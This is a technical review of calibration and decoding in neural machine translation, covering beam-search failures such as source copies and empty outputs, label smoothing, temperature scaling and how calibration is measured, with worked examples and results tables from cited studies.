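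With a beam size of 5, nearly every output was close to some human translation, but the outputs clustered around one or two of the ten. The samples came close to more of the human translations, but the average sample was much worse than the beam-search outputs. Samples from Transformers are also worse than beam-search outputs. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) found that turning off label smoothing made samples from a small Transformer much better, but still not as good as beam search.

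Professional translators probably write more carefully than whoever produced the training data, some of which came from automatic web crawls. Part of the gap in BLEU may therefore mean that the model learned messy data accurately. A second experiment avoids this problem by controlling the data. The researchers replaced a known share of the training targets with copies of the source sentence, then counted copies among the model's samples. The samples contained too few exact copies when the share was low and too many when it was high. But they also contained partial copies, which the researchers had never added to the training data, and counting both kinds together gave about the right rate. The model had learned how common copying was, but spread some of the probability over near-copies. Ott and colleagues suspect that neural networks can't easily give one sentence a high probability without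 also raising the probability of similar ones, though they did not test this explanation.

The fit was much better for one English sentence that occurs almost 800 times in the training data, which include proceedings of the European Parliament. The sentence, a remark about the President cutting off a speaker, has 36 different French translations in the data, and the model's probabilities for these translations closely matched their frequencies.

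LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found a similar contrast between familiar and new sentences in Transformers that generate text without translating. They generated a million sentences with one Transformer, which gave them the true probability of each sentence, and trained other models on those sentences. After about five passes through the data, a medium-sized GPT-2 model had nearly the right probabilities for the training sentences but still underestimated those of new sentences from the same source. Any imperfect model does this on average when the error is measured in logarithms, as it was here, so it is more informative that the error grew for rarer sentences and that the models gave too much probability to ill-formed ones.

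### Ambiguous sentences and lower scores

How widely a model spreads probability across translations also depends on the source sentence. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, trained translation Transformers without label smoothing. They measured a sentence's ambiguity by the number of edits needed to turn one human translation into another, relative to length. On an English–German test set, the Spearman correlation between ambiguity and the combined probability of the 100 best beam-search outputs was −0.53, and the pattern also appeared among sentences of similar length. Ambiguity can therefore lower a good translation's score, which matters when comparing scores for translations of different sentences.

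When the same researchers trained a Transformer to correct grammar, a task with fewer acceptable answers, its single best output had an average probability of 40%. In translation, even 1,000 beam-search outputs together rarely covered half the probability. Stahlberg and colleagues say their results confirm the excessive spread. But a perfectly fitted model would also spread its probability more widely for ambiguous sentences, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the spread is excessive.

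Short factual answers are probably closer to grammar correction in this respect. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, on trivia questions. Ten beam-search outputs covered more probability than ten samples, and most of that probability was in the first few outputs.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared a publicly available Transformer directly with human translators in *What Comes Next?* and found the opposite of the 2018 result. They reused the ten human English–German translations of each sentence, drew ten samples per sentence from the model, and measured how much the translations in each group differed in words, grammar and meaning. The samples varied substantially less than the human translations. For the phrase "reacted cautiously", the ten translators used six different German wordings, while all ten samples contained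 "vorsichtig reagiert".

The Transformer was trained with label smoothing, but this is unlikely to explain the lack of variety, because smoothing spreads probability more widely. Riley and Chiang (2022) used it for that purpose in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*. The two studies of the ten translators' work differ in network, training data and measure of similarity, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result. The reversal does mean that neural translation models do not always spread probability too widely, and that no single correction would make every model's sentence probabilities match human frequencies.

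### High probability without high BLEU

Ott and colleagues also plotted the log-probability of sampled French translations against their BLEU scores for four randomly chosen test sentences. Samples with high BLEU also had high probability, but samples with low BLEU varied widely in probability.

One of the sentences is "Should this election be decided two months after we stopped voting?" Some samples began with "Cette élection devrait-elle", as the reference does, and others with "Ce choix devrait-il". The masculine noun "choix" changes the form of several later words, so the samples that used it shared few word sequences with the reference. Their low BLEU scores were a fault of the metric, since they were valid translations and had fairly high probability.

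For another sentence, about a series called *Sheriff [...]'s Wild West*, a cluster of samples had extremely high probability and extremely low BLEU. These samples repeated the English source almost word for word. A weak correlation between probability and BLEU can therefore come from good paraphrases that get low BLEU scores or from failures that the model gives high probability, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

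The researchers also used the samples to test whether probability is a good way to choose between candidate translations of the same sentence. As they drew more samples and picked the most probable one, average BLEU rose at first and then fell. When they instead used the reference to pick the sample with the highest BLEU, the chosen translations became less probable beyond about 80 samples. Beam-search outputs also had higher BLEU than samples of the same probability, so two equally probable candidates can differ in quality depending on how the system found them.

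### How copies of the source win

After seeing English sentences in the plot, the researchers examined the training data. In their two main training sets, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the target sentences were copies of the source. They counted a target sentence as a copy if at least half of all the distinct words in the pair appeared on both sides. Beam search made copying more common. In English–French, copies made up 2.6% of greedy outputs and 3.5% of outputs with a beam size of 20.

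Copying is improbable only at the start. The model gave the first source word a probability that roughly matched the rate of copies in the training data. After about three copied tokens, it was almost certain that the next token would be a copy too. Suppose that, for a sentence of 25 tokens, a copy has probabilities of 0.015, 0.6 and 0.9 for its first three tokens and 0.99 for each of the other 22, while a good translation has 0.75 for every token. The products are

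$$0.015 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.99^{22} \approx 0.0065 \qquad\qquad 0.75^{25} \approx 0.00075$$

The copy is almost nine times as probable as the translation. A beam size of 5 will miss the copy if five other first tokens have probabilities above 0.015, but a beam size of 20 is much more likely to keep it. This is one reason translation quality declines with wide beams. Yoshida and colleagues point out that length normalisation doesn't help, because a copy is about as long as a translation. In this example, the copy also has the better average log-probability, −0.20 against −0.29.

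Even a perfectly trained model can rank a copy of the source sentence first, just as it can an empty translation. If 1% of the training examples are copies, this happens once a sentence has more than about 100 equally likely translations, according to *Making the Most of your Model*.

To measure the damage, Ott and colleagues trained English–German models on a small set of news commentary that contained no copies, then replaced some of the targets with copies of the source. Replacing 1% of them lowered BLEU by 3.3 points at a beam size of 20. Replacing 10% cut BLEU by more than half at every beam size except greedy search. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that when 10% untranslated sentences were added to the training data, 57% of the outputs were closer to the source than to the reference.

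Ott and colleagues tried two remedies for the decline with wide beams, using a larger English–German training set. In one, they trained a model on the clean news commentary, used it to score the other sentence pairs, and removed those with low scores, which cut the data from 5.9 million pairs to 4 million. In the other, they left the model unchanged and discarded any finished beam-search candidate that overlapped with the source by 50% or more. Each remedy greatly reduced the decline, and using both gave the best result, 0.5 BLEU above the original model's best.

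Transformers copy too, but removing copies helps them less. Borgeaud and Emerson (2019), in *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation*, trained a large English–German Transformer and found that exact copies made up 0.4% of its outputs at a beam size of 4 and 3.8% at 100. The share of outputs containing at least half of the source's words rose from 1.3% to 12.4%. BLEU fell from 25.4 to 20.6 without the rule that discards copies and from 25.4 to 22.6 with it, so copying accounts for less than half of the loss. Riley and Chiang removed all exact copies from their training data, and their Transformers' translations still became shorter as the beam widened.

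Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the experiment of adding copies to the training data, using Transformers without label smoothing. When about 10% of the training targets were copies, beam search with a beam size of 5 produced about 50% copies. MBR decoding, which picks the sample most similar to the others, produced fewer than 10% copies from the same model. Much of the failure therefore came from searching for high-probability translations.

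Flagging low-scoring outputs would miss these copies, because they are among the most probable. In the 25-token example, any threshold low enough to accept the good translation would also accept the copy. Checking how many words the output shares with the source is a better test, though it needs exceptions for names, numbers and sentences that should stay the same in both languages.

There is less evidence on language models. As the beam widened, the Llama 2 translator in *Salute the Classic* scored higher on BLEU and barely changed on COMET, so its output was evidently not becoming mostly copies. But Yoshida and colleagues found that when the original LLaMA's most probable response wasn't empty, it often repeated the prompt. The most probable response from Guanaco, which had been trained to respond to users, was often part of the prompt.

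## Six pre-trained systems tested on the next token

Testing whether a model puts words in the right places, and doesn't just use them at the right rates, requires comparing the probability of each token with how often that token is correct at its position. Aviral Kumar and Sunita Sarawagi made this comparison for six publicly available systems in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Five were recurrent networks: two for English–German, two for German–English and one for English–Vietnamese. The sixth was an English–German Transformer from Google's Tensor2Tensor toolkit.

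Kumar and Sarawagi used teacher forcing, so each system predicted the next token from the correct preceding tokens instead of its own output, which could contain mistakes. They expected good calibration under these conditions, because training loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies. All six systems were miscalibrated to some degree.

### Measuring the whole distribution

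Ordinary ECE looks only at the most probable token at each position. Beam search also uses the probabilities of the second, third and tenth choices, so Kumar and Sarawagi extended the measure to all of them. Their weighted ECE is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lvert G_m\rvert, \qquad G_m=\sum_{(j,v)\in B_m} p_j(v)\,\bigl(c_j(v)-p_j(v)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions tested and $p_j(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $j$. Each of the $M$ bins $B_m$ holds the pairs of position and token whose probability falls in one range, such as 0.2 to 0.3. The term $c_j(v)$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $p_j(v)$ weights each token by how often the model would pick it if it sampled from its probabilities, so likely tokens count for more.

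Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at each of ten positions. The first token is correct five times, the second five times and the third never. Ordinary ECE is 0 because the first token has a probability of 0.5 and is correct half the time. Weighted ECE also counts the errors in the other two tokens' probabilities. The second token contributes 0.3 × (5 − 3) = 0.6 and the third 0.2 × (0 − 2) = −0.4. Their absolute values add up to 1.0, and dividing by ten positions gives a weighted ECE of 0.10.

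Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, later proposed a similar measure for large language models. They considered measuring calibration separately for each token in the vocabulary, but in a test set of 5,000 sentences, 30% of the tokens never appeared and another 41% appeared ten times or fewer. Like Kumar and Sarawagi, they therefore pooled all tokens with similar probabilities, although their formula doesn't weight tokens by probability. By this measure, the calibration of Baichuan-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, kept improving during training.

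### Five overconfident systems and one underconfident one

Weighted ECE ranged from 2.9% for the Transformer to 9.8% for the English–Vietnamese system. When the English–Vietnamese system had an average confidence of 0.98, it was right only 82% of the time. All five recurrent systems were overconfident, while the Transformer was slightly underconfident.

Kumar and Sarawagi attribute the Transformer's underconfidence to label smoothing, which trained it to give the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The comparison by Müller and colleagues supports this, since their English–German Transformer was overconfident without smoothing and much better calibrated with it.

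Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, measured how smoothing changes the probability of the reference translation. They trained Transformers for four translation directions with the toolkit that produced Kumar and Sarawagi's Transformer. For English–German, smoothing lowered the average log-probability of a reference token from −0.38 to −0.48, equivalent to a fall in probability from 68% to 62%. In the other three directions, the average log-probability fell by 0.10 or 0.11. All four drops nearly equal the 0.105 per token that Liang and colleagues derived from the training target.

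Researchers disagree about whether a smoothed Transformer counts as well calibrated. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) reports an ECE of only 1.39% for one under teacher forcing. It cites Kumar and Sarawagi as having found such models well calibrated, although Kumar and Sarawagi call all six of their systems miscalibrated. Despite this disagreement, the smoothed Transformer's error was between one and three percentage points per token in all three studies.

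Smoothing also helps newer models on other tasks. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that training language models to follow instructions made them overconfident on multiple-choice exam questions. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, adding label smoothing to one version of this training cut the ECE from 0.050 to 0.012, while accuracy barely changed (65.1% against 64.6%). Smoothing helped the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less. The researchers argue that small models with large vocabularies are less able to concentrate probability on one token, so they have less overconfidence to correct.

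### The end-of-sequence token

The end-of-sequence token was the worst calibrated. When one English–German recurrent system predicted it with confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the sentence ended there only 60% of the time. The recurrent systems generally gave this token too much probability, while the Transformer gave it too little. A sentence has only one such token, so these errors hardly affect the overall ECE, but they can determine whether a translation stops halfway.

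Kumar and Sarawagi suspect that the networks don't track closely enough how much of the source they have translated. Shi and colleagues point to the end-of-sentence token, which the network represents with the same single vector whether the sentence has 5 words or 50. Because the token is right at so many different positions, the network gives it some probability even at positions where no sentence ended in training.

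To test this, Shi and colleagues replaced the token with 512 separate ones, one for each output length. This greatly reduced the probability of stopping at the first step, which for English–German fell from about 1 in 16,000 to less than 1 in 700 million (log-probabilities of −9.65 and −20.40). With a beam size of 512, the share of the 200 test sentences that received empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2%. The researchers had removed all empty translations from the training data, so the kind of noise Yoshida and colleagues describe can't explain why the original model preferred them.

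The share of empty translations also depended on how predictable the target length was. In a separate experiment without label smoothing, Shi and colleagues removed sentence pairs whose target length was unusual for the length of the source. When they kept only the most common half of target lengths, the share of empty translations fell from 42.5% to 1%.

The Transformer can therefore give the end-of-sequence token too little probability where a sentence should end and too much at the start. Even a tiny excess at the start can make an empty translation score highest.

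Other systems that generate text also still stop too early or too late. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reports that models trained to describe images with long captions often keep writing after covering everything relevant, partly because the training lowers the probability of stopping. In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), a fine-tuned speech recogniser's confidence stayed high after the last correct token, and it kept adding words. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, made the recogniser's confidence drop sharply at that point.

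### How a small error changes the translation

In an image classifier, a slightly wrong probability leaves the answer unchanged as long as the right label still comes first. Kumar and Sarawagi use a two-token example to show that this isn't true of beam search. The correct output is "That's awesome", and the model gives these probabilities:

| Output | First token | Second token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
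| It's ok | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.364 |
| That's awesome | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.360 |

Greedy search picks "That's" and returns the correct translation, "That's awesome". With a beam size of 2, the search keeps both first tokens and returns "It's ok", which has a slightly higher product. If a calibrated model gave "It's" a probability of 0.3 and "That's" 0.7, the products would be 0.273 and 0.420, and both searches would return "That's awesome". The error of 0.1 therefore changed the beam-search translation even though "That's" was still the more probable first token.

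The example is a near tie by design, and "It's ok" wins only if "It's" has a probability above about 0.397. But a wide beam compares many partial translations at every step, so it has many chances to keep one whose probability is too high. Kumar and Sarawagi think this is why translation quality falls as the beam widens.

### Temperature scaling and a more detailed correction

The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a number $T$ before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Engineers choose $T$ on held-out data, and the network doesn't change. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to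 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

In translation, changing the temperature also keeps the order of tokens at each step the same, but it can change the output of a beam search. Suppose that in the example above, each second token has only one alternative, with probability 0.09 after "It's" and 0.4 after "That's". A temperature of 0.8 changes the products to about 0.356 for "It's ok" and 0.389 for "That's awesome", so a beam search of size 2 now finds the right answer. But the same temperature also makes the second-step probabilities more extreme, even though they were already calibrated.

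A single temperature can't suit every token if some are overconfident and others are not. Kumar and Sarawagi therefore let the correction depend on three things:

- coverage, the share of source tokens the model has attended to so far,
- the entropy of the attention, which is high when the model spreads its attention over many source tokens,
- the token's own probability.

Attention determines how much each source token contributes to the next prediction. Four of the five recurrent systems were worse calibrated when attention was spread out. For English–Vietnamese, the ECE was 13.0% at such positions and 9.0% elsewhere. The German–English system built like Google's did not show this pattern overall, but it did among predictions with confidence above 0.8. Kumar and Sarawagi left the Transformer out of this comparison because it has several attention mechanisms running in parallel.

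The correction first lowers the end-of-sequence token's log-probability by an amount that depends on coverage $c$:

$$\log P'(\text{end}) = \log P(\text{end}) + \log \sigma\bigl(w_1 (c - w_2)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned. With invented values of 10 and 0.8, rescaling would lower a 0.5 probability of stopping to about 0.05 if the model had covered half the source, but only to about 0.47 if it had covered all of it. A tiny neural network then sets a separate temperature for each token, based on the attention entropy and the token's probability. The researchers fitted all of this on 2,000 sentence pairs, half from the training data and half from the development set.

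These are the results on the test sets, with a beam size of 10 for the recurrent systems and 4 for the Transformer. "Google-style" systems use the design of Google's 2016 production system.

| System | ECE, original | ECE, one temperature | ECE, full correction | BLEU, original | BLEU, one temperature | BLEU, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese | 9.8 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
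| English–German, Google-style, 4 layers | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 26.8 |
| English–German, Google-style, 8 layers | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| German–English, Google-style | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.9 |
| German–English, standard | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 29.0 |
| English–German Transformer | 2.9 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 28.3 | 28.2 | 28.3 |

A single temperature removed nearly as much calibration error as the full correction in the recurrent systems, but almost doubled the error in the Transformer. Müller and colleagues also found that changing the temperature of their smoothed Transformer worsened both calibration and BLEU. An earlier speech recognition study, *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016), found that a higher temperature reduced errors in an unsmoothed model but gave no further benefit with smoothing.

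Translation quality improved only slightly. BLEU rose by at most 0.4, and the Transformer gained nothing at its default beam size of 4. At a beam size of 10, it gained 0.2, but one temperature gave the same gain even though it made calibration worse.

### Does better calibration fix wide beams?

Kumar and Sarawagi also measured how far BLEU fell on the development set as the beam widened. When they increased the Transformer's beam size from 4 to 12, the original model lost 1.2 points and the corrected one lost 0.4. For the five recurrent systems, they increased the beam size from 10 to 80, and the correction reduced the loss in four. In the German–English system with the standard design, for example, the loss fell from 0.6 to 0.2. The exception was the eight-layer English–German system, where the loss grew from 0.5 to 0.6.

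This supports their explanation, but the test favours the correction because part of the development data was also used to fit it. The correction also makes the model less likely to stop while much of the source remains untranslated. Some of the benefit may therefore come from preventing short outputs, which a length penalty does without any calibration.

Experiments disagree on whether label smoothing reduces the harm from wide beams. Wang and colleagues found that when the beam size rose from 10 to 100, an English–German Transformer's BLEU fell from 27.5 to 26.9 without smoothing but stayed at 27.7 with it. Liang and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 200 and found that smoothing made the drop in BLEU larger in all four of their language pairs. For English–Chinese, BLEU fell by 5.8 points with smoothing and by 3.8 without it. Smoothing can therefore improve token-level calibration and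 still make a very wide beam more harmful, because a small loss of probability on every token adds up and penalizes long translations.

Liang and colleagues reduced the damage by partly undoing the smoothing during translation. They subtracted a small constant from every token's probability, set any negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. At a beam size of 200, this raised BLEU for English–Chinese from 23.7 to as much as 26.5, still well below the 29.5 that the smoothed model reached with a beam size of 4.

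Perfect calibration wouldn't solve the problem either, because even a model that has learned its data perfectly can rank an empty translation or a copy of the source first.

### Predicting BLEU for whole sentences

The probability of a whole sentence is usually tiny and depends on its length, so Kumar and Sarawagi tested sentence-level calibration in terms of BLEU instead. They drew 100 sample translations from the model and used each as a reference for scoring the beam-search output $\hat{y}$. The average is the BLEU score the model expects:

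$$\mathrm{BLEU}_{\text{expected}}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{s=1}^{100}\mathrm{BLEU}\bigl(\hat{y},\, y^{(s)}\bigr)$$

This is the same average that MBR decoding maximises when BLEU is its similarity measure, but here it is used to predict the BLEU an output will actually score. If the model's distribution matches that of the human translators, outputs with an expected BLEU of 40 should score 40 on average against the real references. Kumar and Sarawagi grouped outputs by expected BLEU and averaged the gaps between expected and actual scores, as in ECE.

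Correcting the token probabilities also improved this sentence-level measure for all five recurrent systems. The average gap fell from 7.3 to 0.9 BLEU points for English–Vietnamese and from 6.4 to 3.3 for the eight-layer English–German system. These systems could therefore give users a fairly accurate estimate of BLEU for a group of similar outputs, but only after generating 100 extra translations of each sentence. The calculation doesn't use the beam-search probability, so the result isn't direct evidence about that probability.

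The Transformer's gap was 98.8 both before and after the correction. Kumar and Sarawagi explain that its 100 samples were almost identical, so each output matched its samples nearly perfectly and the expected BLEU was close to 100 whatever the real quality. The correction evidently didn't make the samples more varied. Kumar and Sarawagi left the reason for this lack of variety to future work.

The figure is hard to accept as a measure of calibration. BLEU can't exceed 100, so an average gap of 98.8 would require the outputs to score about 1 against the real references, yet the same model scored 28 on the whole test set. Averaging BLEU over single sentences gives a different result from scoring the whole test set at once, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Near-identical samples are also surprising from a model that was slightly underconfident under teacher forcing,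 and Liang and colleagues' smoothed English–German Transformer spread its probability very widely. A fault in the sampling or scoring would explain the figure better than extreme overconfidence, though the paper doesn't investigate this.

### Why the convolutional model did better

Kumar and Sarawagi also ran initial measurements on a pre-trained English–French convolutional model from fairseq, the toolkit behind the model that Ott and colleagues studied. They found it well calibrated, as Ott and colleagues had, but the two papers differ over how far the result extends. Kumar and Sarawagi criticise the earlier study for relying on a single type of network, but they don't explain why that network was better calibrated than their six systems.

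The type of network is only one possible reason. None of the six systems translated into French, and Ott and colleagues had far more training data for English–French than for English–German. The language pair or its data may matter, because Liang and colleagues' unsmoothed Transformers of the same design were also better calibrated for English–French than for English–German. Researchers would need to train several kinds of network on the same data to separate these influences.

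## Calibration when the model continues its own output

The token-level tests in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* used teacher forcing. In real use, a model that starts a sentence with the wrong word has to continue from a beginning that may be unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this difference between training and use exposure bias. Wang and colleagues thought teacher-forced tests hid its effect on calibration, so they tested Transformers on the models' own translations.

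In one study, base-size models were trained for English–Japanese, English–German and Chinese–English on 1.9, 4.5 and 20.6 million sentence pairs, respectively. For English–German, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 percentage points when the model was given the preceding words of the reference translation (teacher forcing) and 15.83 when it continued its own output, even though it was trained with label smoothing.

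### Marking free translations right or wrong

Once a model writes its own sentence, its tokens no longer line up with those of the reference. Wang and colleagues align them with translation error rate (TER), which counts the fewest edits that turn the output into the reference. The edits also give every output token a label. Suppose the reference is "the old man closed the door":

| Output | the | man | shut | the | big | door |
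|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | correct | correct | substituted | correct | inserted | correct |

Four of the six tokens count as correct. The missing word "old" is a deletion, so it has no output token to label. Wang and colleagues use a simple heuristic to transfer the label from the reference word to an output token, so they can study omissions alongside mistranslations and added words.

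The models were overconfident on many predictions, as image classifiers usually are, but underconfident where their confidence was low. Underconfidence was worse for English–Japanese than for Chinese–English, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the smaller English–Japanese training set.

### Which tokens the models misjudged

The researchers held out 100,000 training sentences and retrained the models without them. They called a token overestimated or underestimated if its confidence bin had a gap larger than the overall calibration error. Because the label depends only on the bin, correct and incorrect words with the same probability get the same label.

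Rare tokens were overrepresented among both the overestimated and the underestimated tokens. In Chinese–English, the 3,000 most frequent tokens made up 87.6% of all tokens but only 77.3% of the overestimated ones. Word fragments were also overrepresented in both groups. Verbs tended to be overestimated, and adjectives tended to be underestimated in the two language pairs with more data. Underestimation was more common in the first third of a sentence, especially in Japanese, while overestimation was not concentrated at any position. This counts slightly against exposure bias as an explanation, because if a model's own mistakes made it overconfident, we would expect overestimation to become more common towards the end of a sentence as mistakes accumulate.

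The kinds of miscalibration also went with different kinds of error. Averaged over the three language pairs, the cosine similarities, which measure how far two groups of tokens overlap, were:

| Error | Underestimated tokens | Overestimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Added word | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.32 | 0.26 |

These associations are moderate at best. Two unrelated groups that each cover 30% of the tokens would have a similarity of 0.3 by chance, and for Chinese–English omissions the observed similarity was 0.31, the same as the figure expected by chance.

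### Dropout and graduated label smoothing

Wang and colleagues then retrained the English–German model with and without label smoothing and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting.

| Training | ECE, beam size 10 | BLEU, beam size 10 | ECE, beam size 100 | BLEU, beam size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.49 | 23.03 | 26.46 | 22.90 |
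| Label smoothing | 14.99 | 24.51 | 15.97 | 24.58 |
| Dropout | 20.75 | 27.52 | 22.57 | 26.93 |
| Both | 14.26 | 27.65 | 14.75 | 27.68 |
| Graduated smoothing and dropout | 5.07 | 27.76 | 5.23 | 28.07 |

Label smoothing alone did more for calibration than dropout alone, but it did much less for translation quality, with a BLEU score three points lower.

The last row is their own method, graduated label smoothing, which smooths more where the model is more confident. They first train a model with ordinary smoothing and record its confidence in each token of the training set. They then train a second model with a smoothing strength of 0.3 for tokens whose confidence was above 0.7, no smoothing for those below 0.3, and the usual 0.1 for the rest. This cut the ECE by almost two-thirds, but BLEU rose by only 0.1 at a beam size of 10 and 0.4 at 100. Calibration also improved unevenly, as the share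 of overestimated tokens fell from 39.7% to 29.1% while the share of underestimated ones rose from 14.1% to 31.6%. The method worked best for confidence between 0.4 and 0.8.

Graduated smoothing also makes sentence scores less like literal probabilities. With a strength of 0.3, a 25-token sentence in which no token is in doubt would get a probability of about $0.7^{25} \approx 0.0001$, compared with about 0.07 under ordinary smoothing.

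Training on additional target languages can have a similar regularising effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) applied the same TER-based measure to an English–German model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs and found it badly overconfident. Adding half as much data for unrelated target languages reduced the number of predictions with confidence above 0.9. Ten times as much extra data also reduced the overconfidence, mainly by making the translations more accurate.

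### Larger models

Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. To see whether this holds for translation, Wang and colleagues enlarged their English–German model, either by deepening it from 6 to 24 layers or by doubling its width. They applied each change to the whole network or to the encoder alone.

| Enlarged part | Parameters | ECE, beam size 10 | BLEU, beam size 10 | BLEU, beam size 100 |
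|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 million | 14.26 | 27.65 | 27.68 |
| Whole model, deeper | 220 million | 14.99 | 28.86 | 28.64 |
| Encoder only, deeper | 145 million | 14.28 | 29.09 | 29.29 |
| Whole model, wider | 264 million | 16.09 | 28.66 | 28.42 |
| Encoder only, wider | 160 million | 14.83 | 28.97 | 29.09 |

Enlarging only the encoder gave better translations with fewer parameters, and the wider beam then improved them slightly instead of making them worse. Wang and colleagues reason that the decoder is more likely to cause miscalibration because it is closer to the output. The best-calibrated model in this table produced the worst translations, but the differences in ECE are small, at most 1.8 points, while every larger model gained at least one BLEU point over the original.

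### How a perfect model would look overconfident

The rise from 1.39 to 15.83 may come partly from the change in measure, not only from the model continuing from its own mistakes. The new measure counts "shut" as an error when the reference has "closed".

Suppose 60% of translators render *Bien sûr* as "Of course" and 40% as "Certainly", and a model's probabilities match translators' choices exactly. The model gives "Of" a probability of 0.6 and, after "Of", gives "course" a probability of 1. Under teacher forcing it is perfectly calibrated, because "Of" is correct 60% of the time and "course" always follows "Of" in references that begin with "Of".

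In use, the model always writes "Of course". When the reference is "Certainly", TER marks both words wrong. "Of" has a confidence of 0.6 and is still correct 60% of the time, but "course" has a confidence of 1 and is now correct only 60% of the time. The ECE over the two words is 20 points, although the model has made no mistake and its probabilities are exactly right.

Some of Wang and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. The tokens their models overestimated included target tokens that shared a single source word with other target tokens, as "Of" and "course" might. Models may also overestimate word fragments, since the second half of a rare word is almost certain once the model has written the first. Wang and colleagues' published code compares each output with a single reference file, so the calculation doesn't account for alternative wordings.

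*Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) measured how often TER and people disagree. Professional translators marked the words that were wrong in 7,000 English–German and 7,000 English–Chinese Transformer translations that already had TER labels. They were told to ignore harmless differences such as synonyms.

| Tokens marked wrong | By TER | By translators |
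|---|---|---|
| English–German | 28.15% | 9.62% |
| English–Chinese | 54.33% | 16.62% |

In the Chinese translation of an English sentence whose speaker is happy "to be asked to speak here", TER marked several words wrong because the corrected version used a synonym for "asked" and put the clauses in a different order. In a separate set of 1,000 English–Chinese translations, the translators found 499 to be free of errors, whereas only 5 were error-free according to TER.

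For English–German, the two sets of labels differ by 18.5 percentage points, which is more than the whole gap of 15.83. If a model's average confidence on these translations were 80%, it would look overconfident by 8 points under the TER labels and underconfident by 10 under the translators' labels. The difference doesn't carry over exactly to Wang and colleagues' results, because they tested other models and let TER move blocks of words, which probably kept some reordered phrases from being marked as errors. But Yang and colleagues' TER labels came from comparing each output with a corrected version of itself. An independently written reference would usually share fewer words with the output, so more correct words would be marked as errors.

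### Evidence that exposure bias is real

The measure probably doesn't account for everything. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested exposure bias without marking any token right or wrong. They trained a German–English Transformer on medical texts and gave it sentences from other fields, such as law and film subtitles. For each sentence, they compared the model's probabilities for the reference translation with its probabilities for a random medical sentence of the same length. Only the first few tokens of the reference were clearly more probable. After that, the two sentences were about equally probable, so a translation that started wrong would lose little probability on its later tokens.

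They then trained the model further on its own sampled translations, rewarding those with higher BLEU. This widened the difference between the reference and the unrelated sentence, and cut the share of fluent but unrelated outputs from 33% to 26%. On medical texts, the original model strongly preferred the first words of the reference, and only 1% of its outputs were unrelated to the source. Exposure bias therefore seems to matter most when the text differs from the training data. Wang and colleagues used standard test sets for their three language pairs, where a large effect is less likely. Neither study separates how much of the 15.83 comes from exposure bias and how much from TER.

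### Calibration against human error marks

Human labels remove most of the paraphrase problem. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, marked each word in 200 Chinese–English translations as right or wrong, counting only definite mistakes. They report that 35.8% of the wrong words had high probabilities and 24.9% of the right ones had low probabilities. These figures show that probability is poor at ranking right words above wrong ones. The paper calls this severe miscalibration, but a calibrated model would make such errors too, since one in five of its predictions at 0.8 should be wrong.

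*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) properly tested the calibration of two language models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, using their translations from English into five languages, in which annotators had marked the faulty passages. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.15 for Aya23 and 0.10 for Llama3-70B. Aya23's figure is about as large as the gap Wang and colleagues found, but the error is in the opposite direction. For Llama3-70B, wherever confidence and accuracy differed clearly, the tokens were right more often than their probabilities implied.

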